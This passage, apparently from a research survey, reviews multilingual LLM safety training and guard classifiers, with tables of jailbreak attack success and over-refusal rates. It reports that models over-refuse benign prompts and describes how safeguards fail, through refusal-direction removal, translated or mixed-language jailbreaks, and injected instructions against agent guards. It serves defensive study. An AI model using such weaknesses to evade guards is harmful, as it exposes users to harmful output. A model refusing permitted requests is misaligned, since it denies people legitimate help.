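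Neuwinger and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on refusals, helpful answers and general instruction data. They then trained it with DPO on answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. They tried this on three families of open models: Apertus (from a Swiss research project), Olmo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and Llama (from Meta). Each cell in the table gives the result before training, after fine-tuning and after DPO. Attack success and over-refusal are averages over the languages in the HarmBench test set.

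| Model | Attack success (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Mathematics (% correct) | General knowledge (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 | 61.6 → 60.1 → 61.7 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 | 70.2 → 63.1 → 64.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 | 67.1 → 60.6 → 62.3 |
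| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 | 72.0 → 65.2 → 63.6 |

Both Apertus models became safer and refused fewer benign prompts. Olmo became much safer, but it went from refusing almost none of the benign prompts to refusing one in five. Ordinary users would see a different rate, because these prompts were written to resemble harmful ones. It is also uncertain how many of the refusals were wrong, because the labels are disputed. If 35% of the prompts labeled benign are actually harmful, all of Olmo's refusals could in principle be justified. But the Apertus models reached a lower attack success rate while refusing only about 6% of the same kind of prompts, which suggests that not all of Olmo's refusals were necessary.

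Llama's over-refusal on the matched pairs returned almost to its original level, but its refusal rate rose on OR-Bench, a separate collection of prompts that seem harmful but are meant to be harmless. That rate went from 4.6% to 35.7% after fine-tuning and 24.8% after DPO. Neuwinger and colleagues' judge model classified about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts as harmful, so some of these refusals may be correct. Even so, testing only on the matched pairs would have missed a large change in how Llama responds to unfamiliar prompts.

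All four models' mathematics scores fell, by 6.8 to 15.5 percentage points. Apertus-8B lost 11.9 points while its general-knowledge score stayed the same, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the drop. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of the general instruction data they mixed in caused it. To test this, they would need to train the same models on that data without the safety examples.

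Training also reduced attack success in languages absent from the training set, nearly as much as in those it included. At least 16 of the 60 languages in the HarmBench test were not in the training set. Languages with no safety data may therefore benefit too, but this result doesn't establish how many languages the training set needs.

### How much data each language needs

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested this more directly. They started with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters from which other developers had removed the internal direction that triggers refusal. They used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, with 2,889 RefusEU pairs per language, and varied the set of training languages. The table shows attack success rates on 1,400 harmful prompts per language. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the smaller ones are Polish,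 Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, larger languages (%) | 8B, smaller languages (%) | 70B, larger languages (%) | 70B, smaller languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
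| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Training on English data alone removed most of the danger in every language, but it left large gaps in some languages for the 70B model. Attack success in Slovenian was 19.8% after English-only training and 1.5% after training in all twelve languages. The paper concludes that the twelve-language mix was best for both models, but its figures support this only for the 70B model. For the 8B model, the mix without English had the lowest average attack success, and English-only training beat the twelve-language mix in the smaller languages. The mixes also differ in total size, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more examples.

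In another set of runs, Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model on one language at a time. Training in English or French carried over well to other languages, while training in Latvian or Lithuanian carried over worst. Refusal seems to transfer best from languages the model handles well.

3,000 English examples may not be enough for Somali. The smaller languages in this test are not very low-resource, and Aziz and colleagues count Polish as high-resource. The test also used models that could refuse before their refusal direction was removed. The removal probably left much of their ability to recognize harm intact, and restoring a behavior may take less data than teaching it for the first time.

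### Recognizing harm without acting on it

How much new training data a language needs depends on why the model fails to refuse harmful requests in that language. Aziz and colleagues argued in June 2026 that in many low-resource languages, models detect the harm but fail to act on it. If so, a few examples might be enough to correct the threshold for refusal, since they wouldn't need to teach the model what harm is.

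In most of the 23 languages tested, a random harmful prompt had a higher harm score than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. The harm signal also causally affects refusal. Removing the harm direction from the middle layers reduced refusal of harmful prompts in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen2.5-7B and to below 15% in the Gemma and Llama models. Adding the direction increased refusal in low-resource languages, though it had to be added more strongly than in English or German.

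The repair described earlier builds on these findings, using a small classifier to decide whether to add or remove the harm direction. One version of the classifier was trained only on high-resource languages, while the other was also trained on 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. The table gives the average harm gap (harmful minus harmless refusals, in percentage points) in six low-resource languages.

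| Model | No repair | High-resource data only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Most of the improvement for Qwen and Gemma came without any data from low-resource languages, but the same approach made results worse for Llama until the classifier was given examples in the target language. So even a method that needs very little data has to be tested in each language.

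The argument also has limits. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier misclassified as harmless, which better calibration might fix. In Qwen, the classifier correctly flagged 68% of the remaining failures, but adding the harm direction was not enough to make the model refuse. Qwen's refusal rate for harmful prompts in Amharic rose only from 4.4% to 32.2%. Aziz and colleagues do not regard their method as a replacement for multilingual safety training.

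### Training only part of the model

If a model uses the same internal parts to refuse in different languages, a developer could concentrate the training on those parts. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried this in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each language, they looked for neurons (single units whose values make up part of each layer's output) that contributed strongly to refusals but not to ordinary answers. They then linked two neurons in neighboring layers if both tended to be active together on harmful prompts, or if changing one changed the other. They call the linked neurons a safety pathway.

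The pathways for English and for other languages partly overlapped. When Miao and colleagues replaced the values in the overlapping part of Llama-3.1-8B with their averages on harmless prompts, the attack success rate in one test rose from 31.4% to 52.7%. Doing the same to an equally large random set of connections left the rate at 31.2%, so the overlap does contribute to refusal.

They then fine-tuned each model on harmful prompts and refusals in English and in translation, but changed only the parameters in the English pathway. Each step of training has the form

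θ_new = θ − η(m ⊙ ∇L),

where θ holds the model's parameters, η is the step size and ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss. The mask m is 1 for parameters in the pathway and 0 for all others, so the rest of the model stays fixed. The pathway contained less than 1% of the parameters.

The table compares this method with other ways of training on the same kind of data. LoRA, one of the alternatives, freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The figures are attack success rates on MultiJail, averaged over languages.

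| What the training changed | Gemma-2-9B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 | 31.9 |
| Random pathways of the same size | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| The whole model | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| A LoRA add-on | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| The English safety pathway | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The choice of pathway mattered less than the paper suggests. In Llama, training random pathways achieved most of the reduction, and in Gemma, LoRA did as well as training the safety pathway. The paper also reports a large improvement for Qwen3-8B, to 8.3%, but its tables give two different starting rates, 15.2% and 28.1%.

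The more convincing advantage is that the training does little harm to other abilities. Llama's score on a multilingual mathematics test barely changed, from 40.7% to 40.9%, whereas it lost 15.5 points on a different mathematics test after MSafeTemp training. The results are not directly comparable, since the training data and tests differed. On XSTest, an English test of over-refusal, refusals fell in Gemma and Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. XSTest doesn't measure over-refusal in other languages, such as Swahili.

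Miao and colleagues also measured transfer to unseen languages by leaving one language out of the training data at a time. Across Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali, Gemma's average attack success on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. The improvement was smaller in Bengali, from 13.0% to 7.3%. In a separate comparison, training Gemma on English alone brought the average to 3.9%, and adding other languages lowered it to 2.3%. Both results fit the pattern in RefusEU, where much of the protection transfers but data in more languages can add to it.

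In *MULBERE*, Dunca, Sharma and colleagues (2025) changed the training method rather than the choice of parameters to update. They used targeted latent adversarial training, which searches for small changes to the model's internal values that push it toward a harmful answer, then trains it to refuse despite them. They trained Llama-2-7B this way in six languages, one after another, with ordinary chat examples in between to protect its other abilities.

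Attack success fell by about 75% in the languages used for training, but this amounts to a few percentage points because the starting rates were already below 6%. In Korean, for example, the rate fell from 5.5% to 1.1% in the better version. The results for Swahili and Amharic mean little, because the starting rates were only about 0.5% and the automatic judge was inaccurate in both languages.

When Dunca and colleagues gave the model this adversarial training in English only, attack success rose from 4.5% to 6.1% in Spanish and from 5.5% to 6.9% in Mandarin. It also rose in English, from 4.7% to 7.0%, so poor transfer to other languages was not the only problem. English chat examples worked better than translated ones, which Dunca and colleagues think is because many of the translations were nonsensical.

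### When training makes a model less safe

Training a model on refusals that look correct can still make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to pass the safety of a stronger model on to weaker ones. They gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three smaller models to copy its answers. On MultiJail, o1-mini gave harmful answers to 3.1% of prompts. After training, the smaller models' rates rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, though the Llama increase is too small to distinguish from chance.

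The most likely cause is the kind of answer o1-mini gave. By an automatic count, 57% of its answers were simple refusals and 33% were what the paper calls boundary answers, which engage with a sensitive topic, such as controversial history, without giving unsafe content. A strong model can judge how far to go, but a student model that imitates these answers may learn to engage with harmful requests without learning where to stop.

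Training on the simple refusals alone gave much better results, although the mathematics scores stayed low.

| Student model | Harmful answers (%): before | All answers | Simple refusals only | Mathematics (% correct): before | All answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
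| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

The filtering helped all three models, but Gemma remained less safe than it was before any training. The lower attack success rates for Llama and Qwen don't show that these models became better at recognizing harm. A model trained only on simple refusals may just refuse more often, and the attack success rate doesn't distinguish between the two. MSafeTemp's matched benign pairs address this problem, but using them means relying on the disputed labels.

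Improving a model's language skills can also lead it to give more harmful answers. Although the training data included no Swahili or Javanese, Qwen3-8B gave fewer incoherent or irrelevant answers in both languages after training, and its harmful answers increased by a similar amount. As in the Somali tests, the original model had seemed safer partly because it failed to give usable answers.

Companies often fine-tune models for purposes unrelated to safety, such as translation or customer service, and this can also change how safe the models are. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless training examples with the help of a language model and translated them from English into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models in one language at a time, then gave them 440 harmful prompts in English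 and in the training language.

Training on the same harmless content had different effects depending on the language and the model. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful prompts in Portuguese as before. Its compliance in English generally fell after training in other languages, so testing only in English would have missed the increase in Portuguese. Llama-3.2-3B became more compliant in English whatever the training language, but when it was tested in the training language, compliance rose for only four of the nine languages. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, mostly became less compliant, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, so it may simply have become worse at following instructions.

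Hawkins and colleagues trained with unusually strong settings, but compliance also shifted with gentler ones. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, and larger models may be more stable. Changes in general ability did not consistently explain the shifts. A company that fine-tunes a small model in Portuguese should therefore repeat its safety tests in Portuguese, even if every training example was harmless.

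### Teaching the model to reason about written rules

Another explanation Zhang, Liu and their co-authors offer for their result is that the students learned to copy o1-mini's final answers without the reasoning that produced them. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, described in December 2024, trains that reasoning directly. The model learns a set of written safety rules and practices recalling the relevant ones and thinking them through before it answers. This should help with translated and encoded requests, because a model that has worked out what a request means can apply the same rule in any language or encoding. OpenAI reported that the training carried over to translated and encoded jailbreaks that its examples had not covered.

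Neuwinger and colleagues' tests give some outside evidence about languages because they include GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment. It gave harmful answers to only 0.4% of the translated HarmBench prompts, averaged over languages, but it also refused 31.8% of the matched benign prompts. Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers at the same rate and refused only 3.5% of the benign prompts. A related model judged the answers, which may have biased GPT-OSS-20B's score.

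GPT-OSS-20B's safety training may have included many of the test languages, so the low attack success rate doesn't prove that reasoning about rules transfers to new languages. A clearer test would be to train two copies of a model on the same English prompts, one with reasoning about the rules and one with final answers only, and compare them in languages and codes absent from the safety training of both.

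## Checking prompts by translation or in the original language

Even a model with safety training in many languages will answer some harmful requests, so an operator may also want a guard model to check each prompt. For a prompt in Somali, the operator can translate it into English and run an English safety classifier on the translation (translate-then-classify), or run a multilingual guard model on the original text. English classifiers have plentiful training data, but the translation may lose the harmful meaning. A multilingual guard avoids that risk, but it works only if it has learned enough Somali to recognize harm.

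### How translate-then-classify works and where it fails

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) presents a system of this kind for 132 languages. A language detector sends English text straight to a safety classifier and all other text to a translator, whose English output goes to the same classifier. The classifier writes a short assessment and then labels the text safe or unsafe, and the service acts on the label, though any of these steps can go wrong.

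Language detection is easiest for a long passage in one language and its usual script. A sentence that mixes Somali and English has no single correct label, and a detector may mistake Hindi typed in Latin letters for another language. If the detector labels a mixed prompt as English, the system doesn't translate it, and the English classifier has to process the Somali. An enciphered prompt has no recognizable language until it is decoded.

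X-Guard's detector also checks for one known attack format that combines several languages, and the translator then translates such prompts piece by piece. On 100 prompts in this format, half of them harmful, the system labelled 83% correctly. Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Meta that reads the original text, labelled 62% correctly. Upadhayay and Behzadan designed the detector with this format in mind, so the result is little evidence of how well X-Guard handles the ordinary mixing of languages within a sentence.

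Translation is the most fragile step. Zhang and colleagues found an error in a test set, where hot-wiring a car became warming a car, that would hide the harm from any English classifier. Slang and slurs are especially easy to mistranslate because many have no English equivalent, according to *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study by Meta researchers. Slang can confuse the classifier even without translation. In one of X-Guard's published examples, the classifier's output gave "beach" as a possible meaning of a misspelled English insult.

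A translation model may also refuse to translate harmful text. If the service passes the refusal to the classifier as though it were the translation, the classifier sees a polite, harmless sentence. The Meta researchers found such refusals with Llama-3.1-8B, and further training on ordinary translation examples made them less common in every language tested. However, the retrained translator improved toxicity detection in only 11 of 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of web text. Refusals also make it harder to create training data, which is one reason Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, used Google Translate instead of a chat model to prepare theirs.

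When prompts are translated before checking, the classifier scores English that often reads differently from the natural English it was trained on. The service usually refuses prompts that score above a threshold the operator chooses. A threshold that works for prompts written in English may be too high or too low for translations from Somali, so the operator needs labelled Somali prompts to set the right one.

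### How translation errors affect recall and false positives

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the translation keeps a prompt's meaning 80% of the time. The classifier flags 95% of harmful prompts when the meaning survives and 30% when it does not. Overall recall is then

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82, or 82%.

Harmless prompts work the same way. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 2% of them when the meaning survives and 10% when it does not, because garbled text can look suspicious. The overall false positive rate is

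0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.016 + 0.020 = 0.036, or 3.6%.

Only a fifth of translations are bad, but they account for 14 of the 18 percentage points of missed harm and more than half of the false alarms. Improving the translator would therefore help more than improving the classifier. A classifier that caught every harmful prompt whose meaning survived translation would raise recall only to 86%. With the current classifier, a translator that kept the meaning 90% of the time would raise recall to 88.5%.

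### How well X-Guard works

X-Guard's translator started as mBART-50, a model that translates about 50 languages into English. Upadhayay and Behzadan suspected that mBART-50 had been trained on little harmful text, so they used Google's service to translate about 39,000 English answers, many of them harmful, into 132 languages. They then trained the model to translate them back. The average BLEU score, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 for the languages mBART-50 already covered, and from 3.6 to a still low 19.1 for the new ones.

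The classifier is a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on about 100,000 examples. Other models labelled each example, and a text counted as unsafe if at least two of them marked it unsafe. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the classifier for giving the right label and the right category of harm.

To test the system, Upadhayay and Behzadan translated 500 English texts into the other languages. The texts were answers from a model with its refusals disabled, not prompts from users.

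| X-Guard's results | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.20% | 70.38% |
| Recall | 96% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 23% |

A rough calculation shows how much of this loss poor translation could explain. Suppose that each translation either keeps the meaning or destroys it, and that the classifier flags a share g of the garbled texts whether or not the originals were harmful. If q is the share of translations that keep the meaning, then

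0.96q + g(1 − q) = 0.65 and 0.01q + g(1 − q) = 0.23.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 0.95q = 0.42, so q is about 44% and g about 40%. These figures are only a rough guide, because real translations can lose part of the meaning. Upadhayay and Behzadan attribute the low scores in several languages to translation failures, which fits these estimates. They describe the system as a proof of concept that needs more training before anyone relies on it.

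### How multilingual guards learn other languages

Multilingual guards avoid translating each incoming prompt, but most are trained on translated data. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 0.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters to detect harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals. The training data was 1.91 million pairs of prompts and answers in 17 languages. About 1.47 million pairs are machine translations of WildGuardMix, the English dataset that MSafeTemp also used, and the rest come from real conversations with chatbots. The translations keep the labels of the English originals, while GPT-4o labelled the real conversations.

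Copying labels from English assumes that translation does not change whether a text is harmful. To check this, Kumar and colleagues had people judge 50 items in each language. The majority labels for the English and translated versions agreed closely, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94, where 1 means perfect agreement. The lowest value was 0.76, for Japanese. Different people judging the same text agreed much less, at 0.46. In these languages, uncertainty about what counts as harmful seems to matter more than translation errors. None of the 17 languages is low-resource, because the team lacked good translation models for such languages.

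Nvidia's CultureGuard is meant to make translated data less American. A language model first picks out English examples that depend on a particular culture. Another model rewrites them for the target culture, for example by changing names, festivals and the groups that a hostile joke targets. A jury of models checks that the safety label has not changed, and Google Translate then translates the text. The process translates each result back into English and discards it if a guard model labels the back-translation differently from the original. The dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages, including some synthetic jailbreaks. Joshi and colleagues used it to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B.

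The cultural step had a small effect. Averaged over eight tests, the guard scored 81.7 with plain translation and 82.8 with cultural adaptation. Adding the jailbreaks and stricter quality filtering raised this to 84.2. These scores are F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), usually multiplied by 100.

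The number of training languages mattered more, though the gains shrank after four. On CultureGuard's own prompts in 17 languages, F1 was 79.1 after training in two languages, 84.3 after four and 85.3 after twelve. Much of a guard's ability to detect harm therefore carries over to languages outside its safety training.

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) relied on this transfer to cover 100 languages after training a guard in only 13. They started with XLM-R, a model pretrained on text in 100 languages. They translated the MultiJail prompts into every language, averaged XLM-R's internal values for each language, and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. They chose one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster and trained the guard on translations of about 30,000 English safety examples. The larger version has only about 0.5 billion parameters, so it takes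 little compute to run.

In separate experiments, Bansal and Mishra tested whether training a guard in one language helps it in related languages. A guard trained only on Hindi averaged an F1 of 86.3 in six languages of the Indic cluster, compared with 82.7 for one trained only on Chinese. In six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained guard scored only 0.8 points higher than the Hindi-trained one. Training on a low-resource language itself added little. A guard trained on Assamese scored 84.7 in Assamese, and the Hindi-trained guard scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained guard was slightly better than one trained on Sindhi. But the machine translations into Assamese and Sindhi may have been poor, so these results don't rule out a benefit from training on text originally written in those languages.

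Two other guards are built on general language models. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, described earlier as a judge of answers, also checks prompts. It comes in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and covers 119 languages and dialects. It is trained to label text as safe, controversial or unsafe, so an operator can decide how strictly to treat the controversial group. MrGuard is built on Llama-3.1-8B. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its training combines supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a curriculum, a planned order of training examples.

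### How well multilingual guards work

Joshi and colleagues compared several guards on the same prompts. The table gives F1 scores averaged over whichever of CultureGuard's nine languages each test includes.

| Test | Origin of the non-English prompts | Llama Guard 3 | PolyGuard | CultureGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard's test set | Translation by GPT-4o | 67.3 | 84.7 | 79.3 |
| CultureGuard's test set | Cultural adaptation, then Google Translate | 71.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
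| RTP-LX | Human translation | 47.0 | 87.0 | 91.5 |
| MultiJail | Translation by native speakers | 78.0 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Aya Red-teaming | Harmful prompts collected and labelled by people | 80.9 | 95.5 | 96.8 |

PolyGuard and CultureGuard each did best on its own test set, which resembles its training data. Both clearly beat Llama Guard 3, but the high scores on MultiJail and Aya Red-teaming should be read cautiously, because these sets were made to contain harmful prompts and a guard that flagged everything would score 100.

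CREST's results have the same weakness. Bansal and Mishra tested it in 11 low-resource languages, using machine translations of six English test sets, three of which contain only harmful prompts. JBB-Behaviors is more informative because it has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests on similar themes.

| Language | F1, average of six tests | F1, JBB-Behaviors only |
|---|---|---|
| English (used in training) | 86.3 | 78.1 |
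| Galician | 86.1 | 77.9 |
| Afrikaans | 84.0 | 75.0 |
| Javanese | 86.3 | 74.9 |
| Icelandic | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Slovenian | 86.3 | 74.4 |
| Georgian | 85.0 | 74.2 |
| Pashto | 83.7 | 73.7 |
| Marathi | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Sinhala | 84.1 | 72.7 |
| Hausa | 83.9 | 71.5 |
| Thai | 84.7 | 68.6 |

CREST has trouble telling harmful Thai requests from similar harmless ones, even though its average scores in Hausa and Thai are close to its English average. Its Thai F1 in the last column is barely above 66.7, which is what a classifier would score on a balanced test by flagging every prompt (50% precision and 100% recall).

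Machine-translated tests may also favor guards trained on machine translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test of culturally specific content that its creators collected rather than translated, the larger CREST model scored 56.8, the smaller one 69.4, and the 7-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard 75.7. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that their translated tests may not reflect how people write.

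PolyGuard's results on mixed-language prompts are more encouraging. On one set of prompts, its F1 was 87.9 in English, 83.0 after translation and 85.1 when the prompts mixed languages. The English words left in a mixed prompt may make it easier to classify than a full translation. On another set, mixing languages lowered F1 from 94.1 to 88.6.

### Learning intent across languages

Jiang and colleagues built MLJailDe to detect jailbreak attempts specifically, not harmful content in general. A guard trained mostly on English may learn to recognize English wording instead of the intent behind it, so they trained MLJailDe to form similar internal representations of prompts with the same label, whatever their language.

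The detector turns each prompt i into a list of 128 numbers, zᵢ, scaled to length one. For two prompts, the product zᵢ · zⱼ is high when their lists are similar. Training minimizes

L_dist = −Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log[exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / τ)],

where P(i) is the set of other prompts in the training batch with the same label as prompt i, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss falls when prompts with the same label move closer together and those with different labels move apart. A Tamil jailbreak thus ends up near an English one and away from a harmless Tamil question. Jiang and colleagues combine this with an ordinary classification loss that gives extra weight to jailbreaks, because the training data has fewer of them.

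The data came from 540 English prompts, which a language model translated three times into each of ten other languages and then back into English. The researchers kept only translations that preserved the meaning and served the original purpose. The final training set had 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks.

They tested the detector on 60 other English prompts, half of them jailbreaks, and on human-checked Google translations of these prompts into the ten languages. The false positive rates below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

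| Training data | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| English only | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| Unfiltered translations | 98.5% | 5.2% |
| Filtered translations | 97.3% | 0.3% |

When trained on English data, the detector caught 35 of 330 jailbreaks. Since 30 of the 330 were in English, it must have missed nearly all the others. Training on unfiltered translations was enough to fix this, and filtering the translations mainly reduced false alarms, from about 17 to one.

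The 97.3% came from the best of five runs. Across all five, recall averaged 96.6% and the false positive rate about 2%. Jiang and colleagues also compared settings on the test data, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new prompts.

They then left out one language at a time during training. Recall in the omitted language was at least 93% for nine of the ten languages, but only 83% for Burmese. With 30 jailbreaks per language, the 95% confidence interval for Burmese runs from 66% to 93%. The test uses the same 30 jailbreaks in every language, so it measures transfer between languages better than detection of new kinds of attack.

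Large general models also did well on these prompts without any special training. When asked simply whether each prompt was safe, GPT-5 caught 99.7% of the jailbreaks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught all of them. But GPT-5 also flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged about 17%.

### When only the language changes

Comparing a guard's scores in two languages usually mixes the effect of language with the effect of differences between the test items. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, separated these two effects for guards on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. Before each action, the guard checks the user's request and the agent's record so far, then blocks or allows the action.

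The researchers translated the user's request into five languages and left the other text in all 1,220 test steps unchanged. They also tried English rewordings and a version with only its spacing changed, to see how much the guards' decisions shifted for reasons unrelated to language. The table shows changes statistically distinguishable from zero in bold.

| Guard and measure (change from English, percentage points) | German | French | Turkish | Swahili | Amharic |
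|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B, recall | **−3.1** | **−4.5** | **−4.3** | **−3.7** | **−7.4** |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B, false positive rate | **+4.7** | +0.1 | **+4.1** | −0.8 | **+5.0** |
| Gemma 4 12B, false positive rate | +0.3 | +0.2 | **+2.0** | +0.8 | **+2.8** |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, either measure | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All the significant losses of recall were in guards with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Open models of 12 to 30 billion parameters were more likely to block harmless actions. An operator who tested only in English would have missed both problems. Some cases were also much more extreme than the averages. When one request was translated into Turkish, TS-Guard, a guard built for agents, blocked 92% of its steps, up from 12%.

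Gemini's stability is less impressive because its decisions stayed the same even when the researchers removed the user's request altogether. In this test, it seems to have evaluated the actions without using the request.

These results do not directly measure how well guards detect harmful prompts, because the danger in this benchmark comes from malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, not from the user. The translated request also sat beside an agent record still in English, and most of the extra changes came at steps where the agent's notes repeated the request in English. The guards may have reacted to this mismatch. Translating the request into English first might avoid the problem, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not test that.

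### Direct comparisons of translation and native reading

*Translate, then Detect* compares the two methods on the same text. It uses ten collections of human-written social media posts and other comments in 17 languages, which people labelled as toxic or not. The measure is AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text higher than a random non-toxic one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the best result for each method in 11 of the languages. The middle columns separate classifiers trained on similar data in that language from off-the-shelf classifiers trained on other data.

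| Language | Native, other training data | Native, similar training data | Translate-then-classify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | – | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Arabic | 0.92 | – | 0.89 |
| French | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| German | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Italian | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Portuguese | 0.69 | – | 0.79 |
| Russian | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Thai | 0.57 | – | 0.67 |
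| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | – | 0.85 |

*Translate, then Detect* reports that translation beat off-the-shelf native classifiers in 13 of 16 languages, but beat classifiers trained on similar data in only 3 of 7. So translation is a strong default when no suitable native classifier exists, but it loses most of its advantage when there is good training data in the language.

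The figure of 13 somewhat overstates translation's advantage. Four of the wins were in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where both methods scored below 0.5, worse than guessing. All four languages come from the same dataset, as does Hindi, which had the same problem. Scores consistently below 0.5 could mean that the labels were reversed, in which case the four wins would be losses. Translation also had more chances to win, because the researchers picked the best combination of several translators and English classifiers after seeing the results. When both methods used the same classifier, translation still won in 12 of 16 languages.

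With one fixed classifier for each method, translation helped more in languages with more web text and better translators. This trend is a problem for protecting speakers of low-resource languages. The excellent result in Amharic, which has the least web text of the 17 languages, does not fit the trend and may depend on the dataset.

The researchers also had Llama-3.1-8B judge each text in the original language and in English translation. This comparison is cleaner because the same model made both judgments. Translation improved its accuracy in six of seven low-resource languages. This is consistent with the trend above, which came from a comparison with a different kind of native classifier. A general model of this size may handle a low-resource language so poorly that even an imperfect translation helps.

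X-Guard also reports results on model answers that may contain detailed harmful content. The table compares its accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3, which officially supports all eight languages.

| Language | X-Guard (translation) | Llama Guard 3 (original language) |
|---|---|---|
| English (no translation) | 97.2% | 92.4% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
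| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |

X-Guard was more accurate than Llama Guard 3 in four of the seven translated languages, but its English classifier was also better, at least on this test. Comparing each system with its own English score is therefore a fairer way to compare the two methods. By that measure, X-Guard lost more accuracy than Llama Guard 3 in five of the seven languages and less in Hindi and Thai. X-Guard did worst in French and Spanish, which are among the easiest languages to translate into English, so its translator seems to be the cause.

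Both comparisons have gaps. Toxic posts are often openly abusive, while a jailbreak prompt may be polite and indirect. The Google service that translated X-Guard's test items also translated the text used to train its translator. An operator choosing between the methods should test both on real prompts from its own users.

### Choosing one method or running both

Translation is usually the better choice when the operator has a good translator for the language but no guard trained on it. It also makes sense when the rules about forbidden content change often, because the operator only has to update an English classifier. A native guard is better when it has been trained on similar text in the language, or when users often mix languages, use slang or type in an unusual script. If a language has neither a good translator nor a good guard, a large general model may interpret the prompt better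 than either, but it costs more to run and may raise more false alarms.

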